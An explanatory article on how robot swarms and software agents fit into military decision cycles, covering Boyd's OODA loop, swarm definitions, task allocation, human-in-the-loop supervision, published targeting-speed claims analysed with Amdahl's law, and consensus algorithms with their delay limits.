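# Robot swarms and decentralised software agents in military decision cycles

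## What decision cycles, robot swarms and software agents are

A military decision cycle is the repeated sequence in which a force notices something, works out what it means, decides how to respond, acts and sees the result. Armed forces have long tried to complete this cycle faster than their opponents, and they are now building robot swarms and software agents to help. Robot swarms are groups of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that coordinate with one another, so that one person can command the group instead of steering each vehicle. Software agents are programs that pursue a set goal by reading data, using tools and exchanging messages with people or other programs. In a headquarters, they sift intelligence reports and draft plans. The two overlap, because a drone that chooses its own route uses a software agent to do so. Both may save time by handing decisions to many machines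 at once, but somebody still has to understand what the machines are doing and be able to stop them.

### Boyd's loop

The usual model of the decision cycle comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who spent his retirement giving briefings on why some sides win and others lose. He wrote little for print, but an August 1987 version of his slides is available as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). The longest set, "Patterns of Conflict", starts from air combat. Boyd wanted a fighter that could lose and regain energy more quickly than its opponent while out-turning it, because its pilot could then choose when to engage and make an attacker overshoot. He generalised from these "fast transients" that, to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's "Observation–Orientation–Decision–Action time cycle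 or loop", known by its initials as the OODA loop.

The four stages are easiest to see in a single machine, such as the drone described in *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The drone observes by combining its sensor readings to detect objects and risks. It orients by fixing its position from navigation satellites and evaluating the situation around it. It then decides on a schedule or a change of plan, and acts, and the outcome becomes input for the next observation. In practice the stages overlap, since orienting can involve some deciding and deciding can require further observation.

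Boyd wanted speed for its psychological effect. He thought the slower side would be unable to form a mental picture that matched events, because events kept changing, and would therefore become confused and overreact or underreact. He wanted a force to compress its own time and, simultaneously, stretch out the adversary's by obscuring what he observes and impeding what he does. A force can therefore gain an advantage in Boyd's sense through deception, without faster equipment. The slide that introduces the idea lists the German attack on France in 1940, the American F-86 against the MiG-15 over Korea and an Israeli raid of 1976 as examples, but gives no timings for them.

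Boyd was using the phrase "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, but in 1989 he still described the process as a straight line of four steps, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog by one of his associates. He didn't need the now familiar drawing of the loop until his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", four slides dated June 1995. Early that year he mailed a pencil draft to the associate, who recalls in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), on the same blog, that they argued mostly about which way the arrows inside the orientation block should point and which of them should be solid.

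Most of Boyd's theory concerns orientation. The corrected drawing in Air University's *Errata A Discourse on Winning and Losing* puts five things in the orientation stage: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis. Observations feed into orientation, orientation into decision, and decision into action. Other arrows carry feedback to observation. Two more arrows, which Boyd labelled "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One leads back to observation, because how people understand a situation affects what they look for. The other bypasses decision and leads to action, as when a practised pilot reacts without deliberating. Boyd labelled an explicit decision a hypothesis, and the action its test.

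If orientation matters that much, speed alone is not enough. The Slightly East of New post *Speed versus Quickness* imagines two sides, A and B. B completes its loops faster but has misread the situation, so it quickly does the wrong thing and gives A an advantage. According to the post, Boyd would have said A had the quicker loop, because A controlled the pace of events. This is a follower's thought experiment and proves nothing about real battles, and the loop is defined so loosely that almost any act of learning fits its four stages. Still, it suggests that machines should be judged on more than speed. Computers clearly shorten the time it takes to collect and process data, but that does not establish that they help a force understand its situation better.

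### What counts as a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) complain that the word has become a buzzword for any system of many machines. They compare a flock of starlings, more than 75,000 rubber ducks floating down a river in Chicago, and a light show in which drones form the image of a bird. Most people call the starlings a swarm but not the ducks. They disagree about the light show. Engineers tend to call it a swarm because the drones coordinate successfully, while biologists and psychologists say it isn't one because of how the pattern is produced. Vega and Nowzari also think that whether something is a swarm depends on the process that produces the pattern.

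Military writers disagree in a similar way. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Swarming and Counterswarming* cites one definition of a swarm as a team whose members use a synchronisation strategy to align their actions in space and time, and another that requires group behaviour to arise from simple individual rules without central coordination. The first definition covers many systems that the second excludes. A workable compromise is to define a swarm as a group of robots that coordinate with one another and that a person commands as a group.

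By that definition, a large number of drones is not necessarily a swarm. *Unleash the Swarm* (2015) states that "a deluge is not a swarm"; its author, Paul Scharre, is a former US Army Ranger who became an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If twenty pilots fly twenty drones at the same place, the pilots are doing the coordinating. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise points out that several drones took part in the so-called swarm attacks on a Russian airbase and on Saudi oil fields, but did not communicate or cooperate to carry out the mission. The light show is not a swarm either, because each drone follows a routine that someone wrote beforehand.

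A centrally controlled fleet may look exactly like a swarm from outside. Vega and Nowzari describe six machines moving round a circle at equal distances, and an observer who has only their positions cannot see the rules they follow. The observer would usually learn more if one machine were removed. In a scripted display, the other five carry on and leave a gap. In a centrally controlled fleet, the gap closes if the controller learns of the loss and sends new orders. In a swarm, the neighbours close it themselves. The word "swarm" is used loosely, and Scharre himself includes central control among the ways to run one, so a buyer cannot tell which of these arrangements a product uses from the manufacturer's statement that it "swarms".

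The neighbours' version is attractive because simple rules can produce a good collective result. In Scharre's example, ants lay a scent trail as they return from food. Ants on the shorter route get home sooner, so its trail grows stronger and draws more ants. The colony settles on that route although no ant has compared the routes. Robot swarms differ from ant colonies in that engineers design them, they can send complex signals over long distances, and they work towards a task that a human sets.

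### Who assigns the work

Software agents pose the same coordination problem as robot swarms, though they involve no vehicles. Unlike an ordinary program, which runs through fixed steps, an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last. For example, it might search a set of weather reports, find one missing, request it from another program and only then propose a route. When a headquarters runs several agents, an orchestrator often divides the work among them. An orchestrator is software that turns one person's instruction into tasks for many machines or agents. The agents can also divide the work among themselves. Designers of robot swarms face the same choice.

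In a simple example, nine drones search a valley for a missing hiker. The map is divided into 36 cells. Each drone starts with four cells and needs five minutes to search each one, so the search should take 20 minutes, not counting flying time between cells. After ten minutes, one drone fails with two of its cells unsearched.

Under central control, all the drones report to one computer on the ground, and that computer alone assigns cells. When reports from the failed drone stop, the computer gives one leftover cell to each of two other drones, and the search ends at 25 minutes. Because it has the whole map, it can pick the two best-placed drones out of eight. But it needs a working link to them. If the link fails before the computer sends the new orders, the eight drones finish their own cells and the two leftover cells stay unsearched.

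Under hierarchical control, the drones form three teams of three, each with a lead drone and twelve cells. The lead drone of the team that lost a drone takes one leftover cell and gives the other to its remaining teammate. The work again finishes at 25 minutes, this time with no order from the ground. Losses are harder to handle when they are concentrated in one team. If two drones of one team fail at ten minutes, the survivor takes on four extra cells and will finish at 40 minutes, unless the ground computer reassigns drones from another team to help it. The designers also need a rule for replacing a lead drone.

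A decentralised system has no single controller, and each member acts on local information and messages. Each drone keeps its own copy of the map and exchanges updates with those in radio range. When one stops transmitting, the drones nearby bid for its cells. A bid is the time at which the bidder could finish the cell, and the earliest time wins. A drone that has won one cell can offer only a later time for the next, so the two cells go to different drones and the search once more ends at 25 minutes. The loss of any one machine does not halt the process. But if only two drones are near enough to bid and neither receives the other's messages, each records itself as the winner of both cells. Both drones then search both cells, and the search ends at 30 minutes.

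The three arrangements perform equally well as long as the radios work. The ground computer's delay makes no difference here either, because its orders only have to arrive before minute 20, when the other drones run out of cells.

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, further divides the decentralised case into coordination by consensus (voting or auctions, as with the hiker) and emergent coordination, where each machine reacts to the others as birds in a flock do. According to Scharre, decentralised groups react faster to their immediate surroundings and cope better with a loss of communications, but they are harder to predict and may need many rounds of adjustment to reach the best overall solution. A central planner can reach a good plan sooner if it has the bandwidth to collect every machine's data. Scharre expects the best designs to use bandwidth when they have it and fall back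 on local decisions when they do not.

The study by Jia and colleagues gives some support to mixed systems. They simulated 15 drones searching for moving targets in a 100-by-100-metre area and averaged the results of 10,000 runs. The drones found targets faster and more often when they were organised in nested loops, with each group reacting locally while higher layers pooled the data and sent back adjustments, than when they relied only on their own sensing range. This is evidence for sharing information, but it provides little evidence about whether drones can do without a centre and none about how they would perform with jammed radios or in real weather.

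### From pods of soldiers to robots

The military idea of swarming was originally about how people fight. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, a study by the research institute RAND sponsored by the US Department of Defense, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000) described small, dispersed, networked units that would converge on an opponent from all directions, strike, disperse and strike again. They placed swarming last in a sequence of four forms of fighting, after the melee, the massed formation and manoeuvre, with each form needing more information than the one before. A melee needs hardly any, while a swarm depends completely on rapid and robust communications. They argued that this was why swarming had appeared only occasionally in history, for instance among the Mongols and in the Battle of Britain. A companion RAND monograph analysed ten such cases.

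Their study treated drones as one of several existing tools. The hard part was organising forces into platoon-sized "pods" within company-sized "clusters", with fewer headquarters above them. They pointed to experiments with Force XXI, a heavily digitised US Army force, in which new connections had at times brought in so much data that command suffered. Three years later, in *Swarming*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2003) objected that some circles had come to see the idea narrowly, as a matter of autonomous machines.

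In the CNAS report *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm*, Scharre (2014) argued that cooperative robots could bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield. In articles the following year, he explained that swarming requires a heavy flow of information, a readiness to sacrifice individual elements, and commanders who will give up much of their control to whoever is closest to events. These are hard to ask of soldiers, but Scharre thought they were ideal for robots. Large numbers of cheap machines also seemed to offer a way to stop rising budgets from buying smaller forces. Between 2001 and 2008, the base budgets of the US Navy and Air Force grew by 22% and 27% after inflation, while the number of ships fell by 10% and the number of aircraft by 20%.

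### The case for speed

Proponents make two arguments about time. The first is that deciding locally saves the time a unit would spend reporting what it sees, waiting for headquarters to consider it and receiving an order. Scharre illustrates this with the London riots of 2011, in which rioters told one another by phone where the police barricades stood, scattered and gathered again elsewhere. Nobody had to seek permission, and the police struggled to contain them. He adds that controlling every drone remotely would slow operations and require too many people. Sanders (2017), in *Drone Swarms*, a US Army student monograph, goes further and applies Boyd's hope to machines, arguing that a swarm could ideally mass so quickly that it leaves the enemy unable to make decisions.

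The second argument is about staff work. Officers read reports one after another, meet, draft a few courses of action (plan options for the commander) and compare them. Programs can process many reports in parallel and produce more options in less time, and they could relieve the kind of overload that Force XXI ran into. Both arguments are plausible as claims about throughput. However, the first rests mostly on analogies with ants, wolf packs and rioters, and under the second, a staff that receives ten plans in a minute still has to check whether any of them is good. Whether the added speed helps depends on which steps in the decision cycle take up the time.

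### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases describe a person's role in a machine's cycle. With a human in the loop, the machine stops at a chosen point and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If a drone in the valley detects a warm spot that may be the hiker, a drone with a human in the loop sends an image, and the group keeps to its search pattern until the operator confirms. With a human on the loop, nearby drones divert at once, and the operator can call them back.

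The phrases apply to particular functions, so one system may use both. Scharre suggests dividing the work among several people, with one monitoring the condition of the vehicles, another setting goals and another approving specific high-risk actions such as the use of force. Each approval adds a person's response time to the cycle. Supervision removes that delay, but the person must spot an error early enough to intervene, and Scharre notes that controllers would also have to learn when their intervention makes the result worse. A person who is nominally on the loop and has a stop button is in practice out of the loop if the link has failed or the machine completes its cycle before anyone can react.

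## Where a decision cycle spends its time and what speed buys

The time that faster machines can save in a decision cycle depends on how long each stage takes. Suppose people run the search for the missing hiker with little help from software, and one pass takes an hour. A drone photographs a strip of the valley (observe, 10 minutes). Staff go through the images, mark anything unusual on a map and compare it with the hiker's planned route (orient, 25 minutes). They choose the next area to search and agree it with the search leader (decide, 15 minutes), and the drones fly there (act, 10 minutes).

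If software lets the staff orient and decide ten times as fast, their 40 minutes of work shrink to 4, but the whole pass still takes 24 minutes because the drones photograph and fly no faster than before. The team can save more time by keeping drones waiting near the likely areas, which cuts the flight to one minute and the pass to 15. If the search leader then wants five minutes to check each proposal before anything moves, the pass goes back up to 20.

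| Minutes | Observe | Orient | Decide | Review | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10 | 25 | 15 | – | 10 | 60 |
| With software | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | – | 10 | 24 |
| Drones also on station | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | – | 1 | 15 |
| Human review added | 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with several processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share, so the remaining parts limit the gain. If an improvement makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

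1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

In the search, orienting and deciding take up two thirds of the hour, so *p* is 2/3. With *s* at 10, the formula gives a speedup of 2.5, which cuts the hour to 24 minutes. Even if the software worked instantly, the speedup would be threefold, because 20 minutes of photographing and flying would remain. A developer could therefore accurately advertise software as a thousand times as fast as a human analyst, even though it would make the rescue team's cycle less than three times as fast.

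As software shortens some stages, the others take up a larger share of the time. Photographing and flying take a third of the original hour but 20 of the 24 minutes in the second row. The search leader's five-minute check would have added a twelfth to the original hour, but it adds a third to a 15-minute pass. A check like this can come to look like the main obstacle even though it takes no longer than before, which is one reason to expect growing pressure on human review as the other stages speed up.

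The simple sum also assumes that the team handles one case at a time. Suppose software flags 20 warm spots an hour and the only free drone needs five minutes to inspect each, so it can inspect 12 an hour. The queue then grows by eight spots an hour. After three hours, 24 are waiting and the newest will wait two hours, even though the software flagged it within a second. The time one case takes is different from the number of cases handled in an hour, and official statements about military software often give one where a reader might expect the other.

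### What the published times measured

The best-known figure comes from Project Convergence, a series of experiments in which the US Army links sensors, software and weapons. After the first, in the Arizona desert in 2020, Army officials claimed to have cut a 20-minute process to 20 seconds. According to C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army's futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence*, the 20 seconds ran from the collection of sensor data to the order for a weapon to engage, and the result depended on network quality and the number of hops the data had to make. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, gave almost the same figure in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, but he counted until the artillery opened fire. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* called the interval "decision cycle time". A gun crew needs time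 to fire after receiving an order, so the officials and Murray cannot have been describing the same interval.

In one demonstration, software found a target in satellite images and recommended a cannon 40 kilometres away, and operators approved the choice. C4ISRNET reported that the steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight, so even faster software would have made little difference to when the shell landed. The reported time also covers only part of the decision cycle, because it leaves out the flight and the work of finding out what the shell hit.

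The conditions were also favourable. Engineers rewrote software every night to fix problems. Murray described the technologies as very immature and expected much less bandwidth in a war, because an enemy would jam and hack the links. Neither C4ISRNET nor Breaking Defense reported how many trials the 20-second figure was based on or how much the times varied, so it is best read as what the system could achieve under good conditions, rather than its typical time.

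In 2024, Alex Miller, an adviser to the Army's chief of staff, claimed that data was reaching weapons crews "two orders of magnitude" faster than in the first experiment. Some of this had little to do with AI. Miller explained in Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) that the Army had stopped over-classifying information, so soldiers could send it to allies and other services without routing it through a person. The Army had also tried replacing slides and dashboards with a shared task board, as software developers often do. The same article reports that some Russian artillery crews could target a Ukrainian position within three minutes of spotting it, without an advanced targeting network. This suggests that part of the Army's original 20 minutes came from procedures it could have changed without new machines.

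People also often cite figures for Maven Smart System as evidence of speed. The system, which the American company Palantir integrates, puts data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets and sends requests for approval up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on interviews and a visit to an exercise. It reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. This comparison of staff numbers doesn't show how much faster any decision was made. Army leaders also hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

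Much of the time saved probably comes from collecting data faster. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes this remark and a Pentagon official who said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor's percentages sound like a rough impression, but taken literally, they mean that software that collected the data instantly would make this work at most 33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law, because the analysis would still take as long as before.

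The most recent combat figures come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. CSIS states that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before Maven. That rate, about 42 targets an hour, does not show how long any one target took, because a force could reach it by working slowly on many targets at once or by preparing a target list before the war.

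Commanders have made more direct claims about time, most of them without a measurement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, but he did not specify the processes in that remark. Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, made a narrower and more useful claim about a specific task. He said that nine crew members had used AI "bots" to convert data to the Secret classification level and put it in aircraft cockpits within two to three seconds, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*. He also said that the command had data showing the tool had saved many aircraft, but the reported remarks do not include that data.

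NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* claimed that the whole process of selecting and striking a target had shortened from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. Seventy-two hours is also the traditional timetable for planning a day's air sorties, so the two processes may have been confused. In a 2026 study, CSET suggests that AI could give the armed forces an opportunity to revisit that timetable. The study found that the main obstacle in both air planning and ammunition resupply was access to data rather than software development. Individual units hold much of the data in slides or in spreadsheets that each unit lays out differently, so faster planning software does not help much while planners are still waiting for data.

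Major Walt Ange of the 4th Infantry Division told The Washington Times (2025) that, with the Army's newer command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the division had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds". The old process took up to 20 minutes, during which staff made sure that the airspace, the soldiers on the ground and the weapon were ready. Ange's figures therefore cover the time taken to clear a strike, and may leave out most of the time spent finding and identifying the target.

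DASH-3, a US Air Force experiment in autumn 2025, directly compared people and software at drafting plans. Software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. But drafting options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports. If all 13 steps took equally long, removing one would save less than 8% of the time.

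In July 2026 the Army declared NGC2 ready to spread across the force after another Project Convergence, this time in the California desert. Its announcement, *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026), credits the system with faster decisions but gives no before-and-after times. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had yet to set concrete goals for its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders, or to track progress towards them. The published figures make it credible that particular steps have become much faster, but none covers a complete cycle in combat, from first noticing something to seeing the result of acting on it.

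### Does the faster side win?

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, promoted the same system at the July event, but Driscoll made a much stronger claim about speed. He said that the side that can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest "wins". LaNeve said that the speed of the fight had changed but the fundamentals had not, and that command was still about a commander understanding the fight and acting on it.

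Michael Raska of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore makes a fuller case for speed in the RSIS commentary *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He thinks that over the next two decades, AI will run some decision cycles almost instantly, far faster than people can react. Sensors would anticipate an opponent's moves, learning software would adapt to the opponent's tactics, and groups of uncrewed aircraft would manoeuvre before the opponent understood what was happening. The opponent would then always be reacting, which is the effect Boyd wanted. Raska expects machines to improve orientation rather than skip it, because they can find patterns in more data than a staff could read.

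As evidence from present-day war, he says Ukrainian forces use AI to sift drone footage in seconds, where people might need hours, and often neutralise threats before Russian forces can respond. He gives no figures for how often this happens. He acknowledges that an enemy could mislead the machines with decoys or false data, and that the machines could mistake civilians for a threat.

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Daniels (2021) doubts that the loop is a good guide to military AI. Unlike Boyd's lone pilot, a large force contains many loops that run at different paces and depend on one another. A mistake in one can spread to others, and hurrying can make the damage worse. Daniels also argues that a force can run through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the opponent is doing. It might do better to wait until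 acting would give it the greatest advantage.

Daniels objects on technical grounds that software may recognise an object's shape without identifying its purpose. Such software would speed up observation but leave orientation to people, and it might add to their work by giving them more information of little value. Daniels draws on a 2020 paper by Goldfarb and Lindsay, whose subtitle describes human judgment as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. He concludes that success will depend on how well a force combines that judgment with what its machines can do. Image recognition has improved greatly since he wrote in 2021, so his description of it is dated. But better recognition does not solve the problem that an image may lack the fact that matters, such as why a vehicle is on a road.

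During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Project Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, retells the account of the survivor, Barakat, who said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people misjudged it. One case cannot show that a slower process would have avoided the mistake, since people working without such software have made similar ones.

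How much accuracy is worth giving up for speed depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the hiker example, suppose that the team loses only time when it chooses the wrong area, and then starts another pass. If each pass has the same chance *q* of choosing the right area, the team needs 1/*q* passes on average. With 60-minute passes that are right nine times in ten, it finds the hiker in about 67 minutes on average. With 20-minute passes, it does equally well if they are right only three times in ten. Speed can make up for a lot of inaccuracy here, which supports the proponents' case.

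But the fast team makes 21 times as many errors to get the same result in the same time. It searches 2.3 wrong areas on average before it finds the hiker, while the slow team searches 0.11. An error in a search uses some battery charge, but an error in a war may kill someone, which the next pass through the loop cannot undo.

The calculation also assumes that the team notices its mistakes. If the software wrongly marks the hiker's area as empty, every later pass will send the drones somewhere else, and faster passes will only waste the team's effort sooner. The error compounds because it becomes an input to the next decision. An opponent who can feed false data into the system has a strong reason to cause such errors.

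Speed is most valuable when the situation changes quickly and a late answer is worthless. Missile defence, an example Raska uses, is the clearest case. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers 100 kilometres in about a minute, so a five-minute review that began when the missile was 100 kilometres away would end about four minutes after it arrived. The defender can also work out possible responses beforehand, because the purpose is narrow and an incoming missile leaves few options. The system must still tell a missile from a decoy or an airliner.

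Speed also matters when the target of a search can move. If the hiker walks at 3 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, then after an hour he may be anywhere in a circle of about 28 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the circle covers only about 3 square kilometres, so a team that responds three times as fast has a ninth of the area to search. If he has broken his leg and cannot move, the area does not grow, and the team loses much less by checking its images again. Military targets differ in the same way, since a mobile missile launcher may be gone in minutes but a bridge stays where it is.

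The value of speed also depends on the opponent. In 2020 Murray said that taking tens of minutes to strike a target had probably been acceptable against Iraq but would not be against Russia or China. That is a reason to become faster than a particular opponent, but saving more seconds after that may be worth little. If both sides automate, neither may gain a lasting lead, and their systems may escalate a crisis before people can intervene.

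A force can use the time it saves to gather more information or study what it has, instead of acting sooner. The rescue team that cut its pass from 60 minutes to 20 could wait 40 minutes for another set of images and still send out its drones as early as before. Cukor's analysts could interpret data during the hours they once spent collecting it. This would answer part of Daniels's criticism, because commanders would have more choice about when to act. But they have that choice only if their orders allow it, and a target such as 1,000 decisions an hour leaves them very little time to wait.

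## How separate machines agree on what they see

The members of a swarm have to agree on what they see before the swarm can act on it, and reaching agreement takes extra time. In a decentralised system, each machine keeps its own estimate of the situation, and the estimates drift apart unless the machines keep exchanging messages. The estimate they hold in common is the shared picture. It may be a full map or a single number, such as how far along a trail a missing hiker has got.

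### From a warm patch to a position

Suppose a drone's thermal camera picks up a patch warmer than the ground around it. Software on board checks whether the patch looks enough like a person to be worth reporting. If it does, the software converts the patch's position in the image to a position on the map, using the drone's location, its height and the angle of the camera. Small errors in these measurements matter. From a height of 100 metres, with the camera tilted at 45 degrees, a three-degree error in the tilt moves the mapped position by about 10 metres. A useful report therefore contains a position, a time and an estimate of how wrong the position may be.

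A drone that receives the report has to decide whether it describes something the drone has already seen. Two reported positions 15 metres apart, each with an error of 10 metres, could easily belong to the same hiker. But if one drone has found the hiker and another has found a sheep 200 metres away, software that treats them as one object will place the hiker halfway between them, where neither drone saw anything. The methods below make machines agree on a value, but they cannot correct a wrong match.

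### Averaging with the neighbours

Once the drones know that they are talking about the same thing, they can combine their estimates. A consensus algorithm is a rule by which members reach agreement on a value by exchanging messages with their neighbours, meaning the members they can hear. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse the standard one. Each robot takes the difference between each neighbour's value and its own, adds up the differences, and moves its own value by a fixed fraction of the total:

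new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ε × Σ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the robot's own value, the sum runs over its neighbours *j*, and ε is the fraction. To ensure the values settle, designers keep ε below one divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has.

Say three drones put the hiker 100, 120 and 200 metres along the trail. The middle drone can exchange messages with the other two, but they cannot reach each other. With ε at a quarter, one round of messages moves the estimates to 105, 135 and 180, and a second moves them to 112.5, 138.75 and 168.75. The estimates converge on 140, the average of the original three, even though the outer drones never communicate directly. In every exchange, one drone's estimate rises by as much as the other's falls, so the sum stays at 420.

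Small changes to the rule can destroy this property. In one version, each drone divides the total by its number of neighbours. The drones still agree, but the result is 135 because the middle drone has two neighbours and so counts twice, regardless of how good its camera is. If designers want better cameras to count for more, they can have each drone multiply its estimate by a weight, equal to one divided by the square of its expected error. The drones then average the weighted estimates and the weights separately, and divide the first average by the second to get the properly weighted estimate.

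### Speed and delay

How quickly the robots agree depends on which ones can communicate with each other. The graph Laplacian is a square table that records these links, with one row and one column for each robot. The diagonal holds each robot's number of neighbours. Every other entry is −1 if the two robots are linked and 0 if they are not. Multiplying the table by the list of current values gives, for each robot, the sum of the differences between its value and its neighbours' values, which the averaging rule corrects.

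Any disagreement in the group is a mixture of basic patterns, each of which keeps its shape as it shrinks. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian are the rates at which these patterns shrink. The smallest is always zero and belongs to the pattern in which all robots hold the same value, so there is nothing to correct. The second-smallest, λ₂, belongs to the disagreement that shrinks most slowly. In a line of robots, the values in this pattern fall gradually from one end to the other, so neighbours differ only slightly and make only small corrections. If the network has split into groups with no contact, λ₂ is zero, because the groups cannot exchange the messages needed to reduce their differences. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, belongs to the pattern that shrinks fastest, in which neighbours in the line alternate between high and low values.

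Delay first affects the differences between robots that would otherwise shrink fastest. Every message describes the past, so after a long delay a robot keeps correcting a difference that has already disappeared. It overshoots, then corrects the overshoot too late as well. Olfati-Saber and Murray proved in 2004 that robots with the same delay on every link reach the average only if the delay is shorter than π/(2λmax), where λmax is the rate at which the fastest-shrinking differences would shrink without delay.

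The table applies both results to groups of 20 robots. Times are in units of one divided by the link gain, which is the rate at which a robot corrects a difference with one neighbour. At a gain of one per second, the times are in seconds.

| 20 robots | Neighbours each | λ₂ | λmax | Time for disagreement to shrink by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
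| In a line | 1 or 2 | 0.025 | 3.98 | 41 | 0.40 |
| Scattered at random | up to 8 | 0.25 | 9.37 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| In a ring, linked to the nearest four | 4 | 0.48 | 6.24 | 2.1 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected | 19 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The eigenvalues in the two middle rows come from example networks in the 2007 paper. The scattered robots, each linked to every robot within a fixed distance, are probably most like a real swarm. They agree half as fast as the ring and tolerate less delay, because some have many neighbours and others, at the edge, have few.

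These times matter when the target moves. Suppose the gain is one per second and the robots start with a disagreement of 80 metres in the slowest pattern. The line needs about three minutes to reduce this to one metre. A hiker walking at 3 kilometres an hour covers about 150 metres in that time, so the robots will agree closely on a position he has already left. A fully connected group needs a fifth of a second, provided that messages arrive within 0.08 seconds. If they take longer, its designers have to lower the gain, which slows agreement down. Even so, if the delay is the same in both networks and each runs at half its permitted gain, the fully connected group agrees roughly a hundred times sooner than the line, though it needs 190 links instead of 19.

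A few long links can achieve much of the gain. Olfati-Saber and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 300 links, and compared a regular lattice, in which robots hear only their nearest neighbours, with a "small-world" network, in which some links connect distant robots at random. The small-world network reached agreement about 22 times faster. The lattice needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed. They also advise against hubs (robots with very many neighbours) because these raise λmax and make the group fragile to delay. Real drones can't choose their links as freely as simulated ones, since distance and hills partly determine which drones can hear each other.

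The delay limit applies only when a robot compares a neighbour's old value with its own value from the same moment. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) notes that almost all work on delayed consensus makes this assumption, and that the Laplacian plays no role when only the neighbours' values arrive late. A later note, *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems*, corrects a serious mistake and several inaccuracies in the 2007 paper. The figures for the line and the fully connected group do not depend on that paper's examples, because the eigenvalues of both networks are textbook results. Later work still uses the two relations. *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) measures speed by λ₂ and tolerance to delay by λmax. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems*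 (2026), a tutorial and survey, associates a higher λ₂ with greater resilience to failures.

### One sighting counted four times

Averaging many estimates helps because independent errors partly cancel. If four drones each locate the hiker with an independent error of 10 metres, the average has an error of 10/√4, or 5 metres.

Now suppose that only one drone has seen him. It passes its estimate to three others, each of which passes it on as its own, and a fifth drone receives all four messages. If its software treats them as independent, it will also calculate an error of 5 metres. But all four messages come from one sighting, so the real error is still 10 metres. Double counting like this is hard to notice because it shrinks the stated error without moving the estimate. A team that searched out to twice the stated error would cover a circle with a radius of 10 metres instead of 20. If the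 error is 10 metres in each direction and follows a bell curve, the team would find the hiker about four times in ten instead of nearly nine times in ten.

The averaging rule avoids double counting as long as the sum of the estimates stays constant, since each original estimate then counts once, however many messages carry it. Double counting occurs when a drone treats a neighbour's estimate as a new reading. One remedy is to label every sighting and send the labels with each estimate, so that a drone can skip sightings it has already counted. This works well in a small group, but the lists of labels grow, and the remedy fails if any machine drops them.

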